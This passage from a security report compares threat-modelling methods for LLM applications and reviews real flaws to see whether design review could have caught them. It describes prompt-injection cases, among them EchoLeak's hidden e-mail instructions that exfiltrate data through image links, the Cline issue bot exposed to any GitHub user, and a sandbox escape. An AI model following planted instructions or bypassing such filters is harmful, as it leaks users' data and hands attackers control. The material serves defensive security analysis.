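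- ADMIn lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds parts such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram. It takes its threats from MITRE ATLAS and from an OWASP catalogue.

The researchers applied all three methods themselves and compared the resulting threats with the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
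|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

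Of the nine categories that applied, AIaaS covered three and the other two methods covered four each. A method published in 2024 for AI systems missed the best-known threat to LLM applications, in a system that exists to process text from outsiders.

The failure is a little less stark than it looks in the table, because AIaaS includes "evasion" attacks, in which an outsider manipulates the input to change a model's behaviour or get around the intended processing. These are similar to prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues left a category blank whenever the match was unclear, so a more generous reader might have given AIaaS some credit. Still, a developer who reads "evasion" in a list may not realise that the model can follow an instruction written in a customer's PDF.

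The blank row for excessive agency matters more because none of the methods covers it. They are built around attacks on a model, its data or its input. Excessive permissions are a property of the design rather than an attack, which may be why these catalogues omit them. A reviewer who followed the model's output through this system would at least ask what it can trigger, such as whether text in a PDF can change another customer's record or decide who receives a report. Applying the trust rule would lead a reviewer to ask such questions, but this case study did not test the rule.

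A blank in the table does not show that the company's system had the problem. Nobody attacked the system to test which threats were real, and the paper does not establish that any of the LLM components had more permissions than they needed. The table measures whether each method prompts an analyst to consider a category. It cannot measure recall as Scandariato and colleagues used the term, because there was no agreed list of threats that applied to the system. Results from one system also cannot show how the methods would perform on others, such as an agent with dozens of tools.

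### What the firm's developers thought of the methods

Seven developers from the company then rated the three methods on seven points, including whether a method identified important threats, suggested clear remedies and would take much effort to use. They rated ThreatFinderAI highest on all seven. ADMIn did worse than the others on several points, perhaps because a third of it concerns attacks on models and the company rents its models from a supplier. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology, such as relying too much on a model's output.

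The developers rated the methods without having used them, after reading a report that described each method, its results for their system and its coverage of the OWASP list. Their high opinion of ThreatFinderAI's coverage may therefore partly reflect what they had just read, and their view of the effort it requires is a guess.

The developers' comments on the threats are more informative, because they knew their own system. They considered prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and thought the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through the cloud services. If others on the team felt the same, the developers learned something new about their system even from an incomplete method. To use such a method regularly, they wanted templates, a short training session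 and integration with their task-tracking software.

### Automated threat modelling

A team may well want to hand threat modelling to a language model if a careful analysis takes 25 hours and still misses most of the threats. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose ThreMoLIA, a system that would do this for LLM applications. It would retrieve a company's design documents and earlier threat models, generate a new threat model from them, and update it whenever somebody adds a component. It would also run automatic checks on the result and score it.

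When Jedrzejewski and colleagues published their proposal in April 2025, they had tried only the basic idea, by describing a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's reply referred to the OWASP and MITRE lists and included a question about whether to analyse the whole system or one component. This is too little to judge the approach, because they had not yet counted the threats it found or compared it with the tools their industrial partner uses. They add that researchers have no agreed benchmark for the quality of a threat model. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old, and current models are far stronger.

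Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, ran a more systematic test of a narrower task. They gave eight open models descriptions of six known threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. By varying the prompts, their format and the way the models chose their words, they obtained 52 configurations. Their main score combines precision and recall, and lowers the result if some of the answers are unusable:

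$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}\,(1 - r)$$

Here TP, FP and FN count correct, incorrect and missing category labels, and $r$ is the share of unusable answers. The best configuration used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with worked examples in the prompt and scored 68.75%. It assigned 11 of the 14 correct labels and seven wrong ones. A program that assigned all six categories to every threat would get all 14 correct labels and 22 wrong ones, for a score of 56%. Only eight of the 52 configurations scored higher than that.

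Extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not reliably help. Some answers described a threat as spoofing but labelled it tampering. None of the models indicated that it could not decide, so a user would have had no warning about which answers to check.

All eight models are small, with one to eight billion parameters, and the largest belong to the Llama 3 and 3.1 families from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do. The task also leaves out the hard part of threat modelling, which is finding the threats, because someone had already found them. A model could label all six correctly and still fail to identify that a stranger's e-mail can reach the sales assistant's Python runner.

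*AegisShield* (2025) describes a tool that generates whole threat models and compares its output with published case studies, most of which cover systems other than LLM applications. This comparison at least uses human analysis as the standard, but the list of case studies includes their gaps, such as a limited focus on real-world conditions. A tool that matched the studies perfectly would have the same gaps.

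*LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) reviews 21 studies from 2024 to mid-2026 that used language models for software security. Three dealt with threat modelling and planning. In one, structured reasoning and additional training on the task led to better STRIDE analyses than a plain request. Another used a realistic cloud-based organisation as its test case. Chitraju and Pritom conclude that the evidence for this stage comes from a few fields and limited evaluations, and may not generalise.

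A strong current model may well be useful as a second analyst, given how much human teams overlook. Its value would depend on how many real threats it added to the human list and how long people took to reject the false ones. Neither the ThreMoLIA trial nor the test of 52 configurations measured either. Neither study compared a security expert's analysis with a model's analysis of the same LLM application from the same documents.

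### Comparing an early review with a late one

Counting threats is a weak way to judge a review. Suppose one review of the sales assistant lists 20 correct threats but misses the Python runner, while another lists only two, the runner and the e-mail tool. Both have perfect precision and the first lists ten times as many threats, but the second could prevent far more harm. Tuma and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recording priorities, but identifying even a high-priority threat prevents no harm until somebody changes the design.

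None of these studies compares an early review with a late review of the same LLM application. A fair test would give some teams the design and other, equally skilled teams the finished system. It would record which serious flaws each group found and how much work it took to fix them.

The nearest comparison comes from the third year of the study by Scandariato and colleagues, when 16 students in four teams analysed the newspaper system after adding login and access control to its design. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average, compared with 14 in the earlier years. The analysis took about three times as long (74 hours instead of 25), and the students found a slightly smaller share of the threats (recall of 0.31 instead of 0.36).

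These were different students, however, and only one researcher marked their reports. The system was still a design, so the comparison is between an early plan and a later one, not between a plan and working software. It suggests that a review takes more work as a system grows, but the students never had to fix any of the flaws they found.

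## Flaws found in LLM applications already built

Experiments on threat modelling count the threats that people list, whether or not anyone could carry them out. Reports on finished LLM applications instead describe flaws that testers, researchers or attackers found, and we can ask whether a reviewer could have noticed each one from the design alone.

### What professional testers find

NVIDIA's AI Red Team has assessed dozens of AI applications and names three findings as the most significant: applications run code that the model wrote, RAG stores have weak access control, and pages that display the model's answers load links or images the model put in them.

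Some applications run model-written code only to draw charts at first, and developers later extend this to calculations or database queries. The architecture diagram has an arrow from the model to a code runner at both stages, so a reviewer could point out the danger while the application still only draws charts.

Weak access control can let users read documents they shouldn't. NVIDIA commonly sees this when the original documents have the wrong permissions, when the application copies documents into its store through an account that can read everything, or when permission changes take too long to reach the copy. A reviewer can tell from the design that the copying account has too much access or that the copy updates only once a day, but not that the original permissions are wrong, for example because somebody once shared the salary folder with the whole company. Weak access control can also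 let too many people write to the store, which a reviewer can find by asking who edits each source.

Image leaks have been public knowledge since mid-2023, but NVIDIA's testers still find them.

Harang's 2024 talk gives a longer list of flaws from the same company's work. It includes database commands and web requests that an attacker could alter through the model, trust boundaries that were wrong or missing from the documentation, badly stored logs, and planted text that falsified summaries or search results. Some guardrails leaked information by refusing to answer. For example, if a filter blocks every mention of a secret project, an employee can try names until one is refused.

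NCC Group, which has also attacked dozens of AI applications, reports that the most serious risks come from mistaken assumptions about how AI interacts with ordinary components, not from the model or the code that runs it. If so, many of the worst flaws involve connections that appear on a data-flow diagram.

Neither company says how many applications had each flaw, so a flaw that testers call common could appear in a tenth of applications or in most of them. The two NVIDIA accounts also describe the same team's experience, and Harang notes that RAG applications are over-represented. NCC Group's evidence is separate, but its clients chose to have their applications tested. Companies that never ask for a test may build worse applications, or simpler ones with less to attack.

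### A data-analysis tool that ran model-written code

One of Harang's cases lets readers separate a design choice from a coding error. The application answered questions about a table of data. A guardrail checked that each question was on topic, the model wrote a Python program to answer it, and the application ran the program in a restricted version of Python. The user then received charts and text.

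A tester got past the guardrail and made the model write a program that escaped the restrictions and could run commands on the machine. Harang advised blocking the release and, in the longer term, running model-written programs in a short-lived sandbox. An attacker might still get a shell there, but Harang said it would have no external network access and would last only 30 seconds.

The coding error was a gap in the restrictions, which nobody could have found before the restrictions existed. The design relied on those restrictions alone to protect the machine from a program written by the model. A reviewer could have questioned that choice without knowing any Python, by asking what an attacker would control if the restrictions failed.

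Closing the gap would have corrected the coding error but left the design choice in place. The developers of LangChain, a widely used framework for LLM applications, tried closing such gaps in a similar component. They blocked a list of dangerous commands and extended it after researchers found a way around it, but researchers got around the longer list too. One developer eventually conceded that this kind of filtering could not guarantee safety, and the team moved the component to a separate package for experimental code.

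### Counts from public records

The LangChain case comes from *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which gives some of the numbers that the testers leave out. The researchers collected 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular open-source agent projects, including frameworks that other developers build on. They drew on a public vulnerability database, the projects' security advisories and public bug reports, and sorted the flaws by location and cause.

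| Part of the application | Flaws | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | 95 | Missing checks before a privileged action (34) |
| Tools | 68 | Model output goes straight into a tool (52) |
| Presentation of results | 29 | A malicious script runs in the browser without the model's involvement (25) |
| Retrieval | 12 | The application loads untrusted documents (9) |
| Parser for model output | 7 | The parser mishandles certain outputs (7) |
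| Prompts, model and other | 10 | Various |

The 52 flaws in the tools row most closely match the dangerous components that threat modelling is meant to find. A diagram shows that the model's output reaches a database or a code runner, but not whether the programmer will check it properly. The 34 missing checks are harder to classify, because either the designer or the programmer may have forgotten them.

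A design review that caught every flaw in both groups would still have missed 135 of the 221. Most of those 135 were conventional programming mistakes, such as careless handling of file names. A team that held an architecture review but skipped code review would therefore leave many flaws undiscovered.

The flaws that a design review is most likely to catch may be among the more serious. On the usual 0-to-10 severity scale, code injection averaged 9.24 and malicious scripts in web pages averaged 6.73. When an attacker controls what a model sends to a code runner, the typical result is code injection, though it also has causes that do not involve a model.

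Flaws in how the model connects to tools were also hard to repair in code. Developers tried to fix 159 of the 221 vulnerabilities, but 43 of the 159 remained exploitable. In 24 of those 43, the model's output reached a tool. Some developers thought a complete fix was impossible. A developer of LlamaIndex, another framework, wrote about its tool for turning questions into database queries: "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL." LlamaIndex considers application developers responsible for using the tool safely. Its safety in their applications depends largely on a design decision about which database account runs the queries and what that account may change.

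*Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, examines 50 GitHub security advisories up to June 2025. Of these, 29 concerned three frameworks for running or connecting to models, and 21 concerned applications. The most common application flaw, with six advisories, let an attacker make the server fetch a web address the attacker chose. The next most common, with five, let an attacker store malicious scripts in web pages.

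Gomez-Rangel and colleagues classified only three of the application flaws as specific to LLMs, and all three had ordinary causes. In one, a missing authorisation check let strangers access other people's chats. Four of the 50 flaws had no patch. The researchers argue that at least two of these, a database injection and an access control failure, may need restructuring rather than just a small correction. They judged this from the type of flaw, since nobody had carried out the repairs.

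*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit only through a model's output or decisions. Five researchers identified them by reviewing 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI components. In 20 of the 41, the application executed code or expressions that the model had generated. Seven involved generated database queries, seven involved generated tool actions, four involved unsafe display of output, and three involved faulty parsing. Just over half of the 41 were critical.

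The studies' estimates of how many flaws involve the model differ widely, mainly because of what they counted:

| Sample | Which flaws count as LLM-specific | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 221 flaws in 50 agent projects | An attack has to pass through the prompts, the model or the retrieval system | 82 (37.1%) |
| 21 advisories for LLM applications | The damage affects the model's functions or data | 3 (14.3%) |
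| 2,888 flaws in AI components | The model's output or decision triggers the flaw | 41 (1.4%) |

None of these percentages estimates how many flaws a design review would catch. The bottom row includes general AI software that may not contain a language model. The middle row includes ordinary access failures, which a reviewer might well have found in the design.

The same flaw can also count as a coding error in one classification and a design problem in another. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. Under the standard labels for software weaknesses, they found familiar mistakes and no new kind of programming error specific to LLMs. They then sorted a sample of 100 advisories by the 2025 OWASP categories. Supply chain applied to 44 advisories, excessive agency to 20 and prompt injection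 to 18. Eight advisories fell under both excessive agency in the OWASP categories and command injection in the standard labels. A reader who sees only the standard label would look for the faulty line of code and could overlook that the model didn't need access to the tool.

All these studies cover publicly disclosed flaws in open-source software. Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu started with 89 popular applications, but all 21 advisories came from just ten of them. The other 79 may be secure, or nobody may have looked at them closely.

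*Rising Fast, Prone to Risk* (Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues), a companion study that also covered 89 applications, recorded design choices instead of flaws. It found that 32 applications logged users' questions or the model's answers, and 52 supported only a single user. Either choice can be harmless on one person's laptop but dangerous on a shared server. The study drew on documentation, configuration files and source code, but a team could give a reviewer the same information before writing any code.

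### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their e-mails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee an e-mail. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the e-mail, instructions hidden in it made the model leak sensitive information through an image address, as in the example of Hartmann's discount.

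*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines the defences that should have stopped this attack. A classifier checked for prompt injections, but the e-mail read like instructions to a human employee. A filter removed external links from answers but missed one valid way of writing them. A content security policy limited the sites from which the browser could load images but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, before the attack became public in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

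The design would have shown that text from outsiders and confidential files appeared in the same prompt, and that answers could make the browser load images. This combination fails the confidentiality test. Reddy and Gujral likewise classify retrieving outside e-mail into an internal query as a violation of least privilege and as insecure design. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report in a note with the same title, called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products.

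The Copilot flaw does not show that Microsoft needed a better design review. Its engineers had built defences against injected text and external links and images, so they had probably recognised the danger. They kept the risky combination because it made Copilot useful, and relied on the defences around it. A design review could have shown that security depended entirely on those defences, but not that the link filter would miss a particular notation, because that was an error in the filter's code.

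The case also shows that a content security policy's list of approved sites protects the data only if none of those sites passes requests on to others. For the sales assistant, the team would have to make sure that the company's own picture server never fetches images from elsewhere.

### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline makes an open-source programming assistant. In December 2025, its developers added an automated job to their GitHub project that used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse and respond to each new issue, such as a bug report. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and the model could run commands on the machine that handled the issue.

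The job could read the source code on GitHub and write to issues, but it could not change the code. However, it shared a cache of reusable files with another job that published new versions of Cline every night. An attacker who took control of the model could plant files in the cache, wait for the publishing job to use them, and steal the credentials for releasing software to Cline's users.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and received no answer to several messages. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure on 9 February. It also tried to replace the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one. Eight days later, somebody used the credential that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It installed another, harmless program on users' computers and remained the current release for about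 eight hours.

In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache. Khan could not establish whether they had got in through the issue-sorting job, but considers it the most obvious route.

The trust rule would have flagged this design, because the model could run commands and the least trusted person who could write to the prompt was anyone with a GitHub account. Cline describes the arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

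The route to the release credentials was less obvious because GitHub lets every job in a project use the cache, even one whose configuration doesn't refer to it. A diagram of the issue-sorting job would probably have omitted this connection. Without knowing how an attacker would use the model's access to commands, a reviewer could still have recommended removing it. A design review could not have prevented the mistake with the credential, which happened during the repair.

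### Where each flaw becomes visible

The table sorts these flaws by the earliest point at which a competent reviewer could have seen them. "Code" includes configuration files.

| Flaw | First visible in | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written programs run without a sandbox | Design | The path from the model to the code runner |
| A RAG system copies documents through an account that can read everything | Design | The permission plan |
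| Outsiders can add text to a RAG store | Design | The list of people who can write to each source |
| An answer page loads images from any site | Design | The list of everyone who receives the output |
| Copilot combines outside e-mail, confidential files and images in answers | Design | The data flows into and out of the prompt |
| Any GitHub user can reach a model that runs commands | Design | The source of the prompt and the list of tools |
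| The restrictions on Python have a gap | Code | A close reading of the restrictions |
| Copilot's filter overlooks one way of writing links | Code | A comparison with the rules for writing links |
| A function accepts unsafe file names | Code | The line that opens the file |
| Cline's release job uses a cache that other jobs can fill | Code | The job's configuration, read by someone who knows GitHub's rules |
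| A classifier misses a carefully worded e-mail | Testing | Attempts with varied wording |
| An approved Microsoft service passes requests on to other sites | Testing | Requests to the approved services |
| Employees can find files that someone shared by mistake | Testing | Searches from an ordinary employee's account |
| The model follows a planted instruction | Testing | Repeated attempts on the running application |

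Some of these entries are debatable. An engineer who had worked on the Teams service might have known that it forwarded requests, and so would have recognised the problem from the design. An unusually detailed design might specify which notations the link filter has to recognise.

The flaws in the design group also look more obvious now than they did at the time. Someone who knows how the Cline attack worked will immediately notice the connection between public issues and the command tool, but a reviewer looking at a diagram with 40 connections may miss it. The STRIDE experiments found that teams overlook a large share of threats. None of these cases includes a test of whether reviewers could find the flaws in the original plans without knowing what had gone wrong.

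Hindsight is less of a problem for flaws that were publicly known before the team built its application. Image leaks had been known for well over a year when Aim Labs reported EchoLeak. Khan points out that the security company Aikido had described the dangerous configuration that Cline used. A reviewer who followed such reports would only have had to recognise a known pattern.

### Unpredictable models and fixed permissions

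A sceptic could object that a diagram doesn't show how a model will behave, and that behaviour is the new and risky part of an LLM application. The testing group in the table gives this objection some support. Khan had to try the planted instruction on a copy of Cline's project to learn that Claude would follow it, which it did in every attempt. Ravia had to test whether the e-mail would get past Microsoft's classifier. Harang adds that a model chooses its words partly at random, so even an unlikely output will appear eventually.

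The usual reply is that a reviewer can predict what the model has permission to do, and that the trust rule does not depend on how often injections succeed. Harang therefore advises teams to build the parts that receive the model's output as if they were exposed directly to the internet. To find the flaw in Cline, a reviewer needed to know only that strangers could send input to a model that runs commands. The same reasoning applies to the data-analysis tool and most of the flaws in the design group.

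The reply is less convincing when a system's actual permissions differ from its documented ones. Microsoft's policy appeared to confine images to approved sites, and Cline's issue-sorting job appeared unable to affect releases, but each system had an ability that its description did not mention. Testers therefore need to check the permissions as well as the model.

Permissions also offer little protection against harm from actions they allow. Harang's list includes falsified summaries, wrong answers and search results corrupted for one victim. If a line in a stranger's e-mail makes the sales assistant misreport Hartmann's last discount, the assistant has only read a message and shown text to the salesperson, both of which the design allows. A reviewer can foresee that this might happen, but the team has to test the running assistant to find out how often it does.

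## Project records on the cost of fixing problems late

A team has much more reason to look for design flaws before writing code if repairing them after release is expensive. Security vendors often warn that it is. For example, Synopsys' *Cost to Fix Bugs During Each SDLC Phase* states that fixes become exponentially more expensive as a project moves through the software development life cycle (SDLC).

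The warning that problems cost much more to fix late can refer to the average issue or to a few structural flaws, such as a badly designed data store that other systems have come to rely on. The available records mostly provide evidence on the average issue, while the case for an architecture review depends more on the structural flaws. Nearly all the records concern conventional software.

### Where the multipliers come from

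The best-known source is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Its curve for large projects shows the cost of fixing a problem rising about a hundredfold before the customer receives the software. Boehm used data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, mostly from the 1970s. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced these four sources and found no published data points that anyone could reanalyse. For two of the sources, it is unclear whether "cost" meant working time or money.

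Boehm's later statements are more moderate. Boehm and Basili write in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as one during requirements and design, but that the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems. They add that good architecture greatly reduces this increase in cost, even in large critical systems, because it confines most fixes to small modules.

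NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002) is the usual source for the claim that fixing a problem late costs thirty times as much. The figure comes from a table marked "Example Only". Another table shows increases of up to 880 times, based on a 1995 study at the telecommunications company Nortel. That result depends on assuming that fixing a requirement costs about as much as handling a returned circuit card.

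The NIST report does contain some new evidence. Its researchers interviewed ten developers of engineering software, but only four completed most of the survey. The others usually could not because their companies did not track the figures. The developers estimated that a requirements error takes 2 hours to fix if it is found immediately and 10 hours if it is found after release. Makers of routers and switches estimated 1.2 and 18.7 hours. The later fixes take 5 and about 16 times as long, but these ratios rest on a few people's estimates. The report also miscalculates the average time per bug for routers and switches. It gives 17.4 hours, which is more than its highest average for any stage, 15.3. Its other figures imply about 8 hours.

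NIST also estimated that inadequate testing cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year. It extrapolated that figure from two groups of industries, and the figure is of little use for estimating the cost of fixing any particular flaw late.

Even less evidence supports the ratio attributed to IBM. Roger Pressman's software engineering textbook gives the cost of fixing an error as 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cites 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", an internal training programme. Laurent Bossavit describes his search for the source in *Rubric*, an online research note, and he found no project data. Synopsys cites the same institute for a sixfold increase in cost between design and implementation.

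Repeated citation makes the evidence look broader than it is. Menzies and colleagues checked nine references that Stecklein and colleagues had listed as studies of error costs, and found that only Boehm's book contained data from real projects and four were invented examples. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) still cites cost increases of up to 100 times to support checking data labels early, though it treats the effect in its own field as a hypothesis.

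Some projects, including five at NASA, reported that problems cost much more to fix later. Participants from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that late fixes on large projects cost over 100 times as much as early ones, but they gave no data that others could check.

### Time records from 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues had much better records. Their 171 projects ran between 2006 and 2014 and produced software for products such as banking systems, web portals and medical devices. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. All the teams planned and recorded their work using the Team Software Process (TSP), which came from the employer of two of the paper's four authors.

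Developers logged their working time to the minute, along with the phase in which each issue arose and the phase in which they fixed it. For a task such as a design inspection or a round of testing, the researchers calculated

$$\text{time per issue} = \frac{\text{working time on the task}}{\text{number of issues fixed in it}}$$

The time to resolve an issue includes finding it, preparing a fix and checking it. The table compares issues caught in the first review of the phase where they arose with those that remained until system testing. The 90th percentile is the time within which nine out of ten issues were resolved.

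| Where the issue arose | Median, first review | Median, system test | 90th percentile, first review | 90th percentile, system test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 min | 24 min | 42 min | 126 min |
| Design | 11 min | 13 min | 37 min | 40 min |
| Code | 10 min | 13 min | 35 min | 47 min |

None of these increases is close to a factor of 100, and the figures for design issues hardly changed. The only statistically significant difference between phases was a threefold rise for planning issues that survived until unit testing. Menzies and colleagues conclude that a large delay effect is not a general law of software, though it may still occur in some projects.

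The records are strong evidence against the first claim, at least for small and medium-sized projects run this carefully. They are less informative about rare flaws that take a long time to fix. The formula divides a task's time evenly among its issues, so a flaw that took all day appears quick to fix if the same round of testing also fixed 20 typing errors. About a quarter of all fixes were simple changes to documentation. The researchers did not analyse severity, and they had no data from after delivery, when customers and other systems depend on the software.

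The requirements figures also vary widely. The median requirements issue found in system testing took 24 minutes to fix, but at least a quarter took 108 minutes or more. This could be noise, or a minority of issues may really have become harder to fix.

The study also can't show what happens to teams that skip early review, because TSP teams review and inspect their designs. These teams removed 44% of their defects before coding. If the reviews caught most of the serious design flaws, few would have been left to cause expensive repairs later.

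### Replies and later records

In a review with the same title as the paper, Wilson (2021) admits to having taught Boehm's curve for over twenty years and accepts that the data contradict it. Hillel Wayne, writing in the newsletter *Computer Things* (2021), is less convinced. Wayne says the IBM chart was apparently made up but objects that every project in the Menzies study used the same demanding process. Wayne tentatively concludes that a few bugs are much more expensive to fix than the rest and that these tend to be design issues. Wayne's main example is Dewayne Perry's analysis, in which the bugs that took six days or more to fix included unexpected interactions between features and unacceptable whole-system performance. Wayne did not check all the supporting papers for serious mistakes, so the conclusion remains an informed opinion.

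On his blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones analysed 7,503 fixes from one avionics project in *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020). Fixes took slightly longer when more phases separated the mistake from its discovery, but that distance explained only 6% of the variation in fixing time. Including who made the fix and a small allowance for practice raised the figure to 14%. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), Jones again found a general upward trend in the same project. Most of the fixes took less than ten minutes, so they provide little evidence about structural changes.

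Jones's data came from a paper on software security, but the fixes covered mistakes of every kind. Ben Othmane, Chehrazi and colleagues used the software company SAP's records of security issues to build models that predict how long a fix will take (*Time for Addressing Software Security Issues*, 2016). They found that the dominant factors were the structure of the software, the fixing process and the development group. According to *Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches* (2022), the component that contained the flaw was more useful for prediction than the type of flaw. These findings make it plausible that architecture affects the cost of a security fix, but they do not show how much finding the flaw earlier would have saved.

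The records closest to LLM applications cover servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines 41 repairs to such servers. The average repair changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files. Developers made 36 of the repairs by writing the code more securely or cleaning the input. They removed a feature in three cases and moved something into an isolated environment in two. A design review might have proposed these five changes. Four of the 41 flaws remained exploitable after repair.

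An average of 204 lines is more than a quick patch, though a few very large repairs could account for much of that average. The paper counts lines of code rather than hours, and it has no comparison group of flaws that developers caught at the design stage.

There is little direct evidence on architecture. In a million-line missile defence system that Menzies and colleagues cite, design changes took about twice as much effort as changes to the code or tests. They also accept that early mistakes in a basic architecture may become too expensive to correct, and give the design of an aircraft carrier as an example. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) predicts that costs will rise most when an error is embedded in the architecture, contracts or stored data, but calls this a judgement, not a measurement. The argument that options narrow as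 others build on a decision suggests the same pattern, but it is not based on measurement either.

### One expensive flaw among a thousand issues

An invented example shows how a few flaws can become far more expensive while the average barely moves. Suppose the sales assistant has 1,000 issues. It takes half an hour to fix each of 999 of them, early or late. The other is a search index that does not record who wrote each passage. Adding the author to the design takes one hour, but rebuilding the index after release takes 40. The average times are

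$$\text{early} = \frac{999 \times 0.5 + 1}{1000} = 0.5005 \text{ hours}$$

$$\text{late} = \frac{999 \times 0.5 + 40}{1000} = 0.5395 \text{ hours}$$

The average rises from 30.0 to 32.4 minutes, or about 8%, and the median stays at 30. A researcher could easily dismiss that difference as noise, although one flaw now takes 40 times as long to fix.

Real projects are probably less extreme. Boehm and Basili estimate that 20% of defects cause about 80% of avoidable rework, which is effort that finding problems earlier would have reduced or prevented. They name two major sources of this rework: hasty requirements and designs that cover only the normal case. A design that assumes nobody will e-mail malicious instructions to the assistant covers only the normal case.

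Repair time also leaves out the damage a flaw does before it is fixed. Cline needed only 30 minutes to remove its issue-sorting job, but the harm came from the stolen release credential. A team comparing only the hours needed for an early and a late fix would have seen little reason to review that design.

### When AI writes the code

When a late fix mostly involves rewriting code, AI coding agents weaken the argument that fixing problems late costs more. For example, if the Python runner has to be replaced with a set of fixed functions, an agent may be able to write and test them in an afternoon.

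Agents save less time on other parts of the work. In *Project implementation time savings using coding agents* (2026), Jones examined 289 mostly safety-critical projects and found that coding took up 32% of the time on average. Even if agents eliminated 90% of that work, total project time would fall by only 29%. Jones also estimated that halving testing time would save proportionally less in larger projects. These are projections from assumed savings, not measurements of teams that used agents. They also cover whole projects, and rework may involve a different mix of tasks.

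Suppose programming takes 10 of the 40 hours needed to repair the search index late. The other 30 go to finding out who wrote old passages, getting permission to read the original files again and helping salespeople whose searches no longer work. An agent that cuts programming time by 90% would reduce the repair to 31 hours. If it also cut each of the 999 ordinary fixes from 30 minutes to three, they would take about 50 hours in total instead of 500. The index would then account for 38% of the late repair time, up from 7%. Faster programming would make the average issue less worth catching early, but structural flaws would make up more of the remaining repair time.

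This depends on what the agent can't do. It might identify most authors from file histories, which would save many of the 30 hours, but it can't make a supplier accept a new contract or regain the trust of customers who relied on a feature the company has withdrawn.

When code costs little to write, the best time for the review may also change. A team could have an agent build a rough version of the sales assistant in a day, try it on invented e-mails and throw it away. Some problems are easier to see in a working program than in a diagram. The team loses little by holding the review after this experiment, provided that nobody has yet connected real data, signed a contract or promised the feature to customers. For such a team, holding the review before any of those steps matters more than holding it before coding starts.

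Neither the records of the MCP repairs nor Jones's projections include a comparison of rework on AI-written applications with and without an early review, so it is a matter of judgement how much the ease of producing code with AI weakens the case for an early review.

### What an early review costs

The time saved on repairs has to pay for the review itself. In the STRIDE experiment on the newspaper system, the average student team worked for 25.1 hours and found 36% of the threats. If a similar review had a 36% chance of revealing the search index problem, it would save 39 hours about a third of the time:

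$$0.36 \times 39 \approx 14 \text{ hours}$$

If we count only repair time, the review would lose about 11 hours. To break even, it would need a possible saving of about 70 hours from one or more flaws. Preventing a data theft could make the review worthwhile, as could shortening it. Two hours of listing who can write to each source and what the model can trigger might catch the same flaw in much less time. This favours a short review of the dangerous components over a complete list of threats, at least for a small application.

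Waiting for a security review can use more working time than the review itself. If five developers wait three days for a security expert, the company loses up to 15 working days, depending on how much other work they have. A late finding can also cause a delay, as when the tester advised blocking the release of the data-analysis tool. None of these records includes a comparison of the two kinds of delay.

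Some of the effort is also wasted. A reviewer may spend a day on the e-mail tool before the sales department decides that it doesn't want the assistant to send e-mail. Other designs change after approval, and the team must then repeat the review or rely on one that no longer describes the system. Boehm and Basili observe that requirements often emerge while people try out prototypes, and they warn against treating every useful change as an avoidable defect. Early review is better suited to decisions that are unlikely to change, such as which confidential data the assistant will read, than to details the team is likely to redesign, such as those of the answer page.

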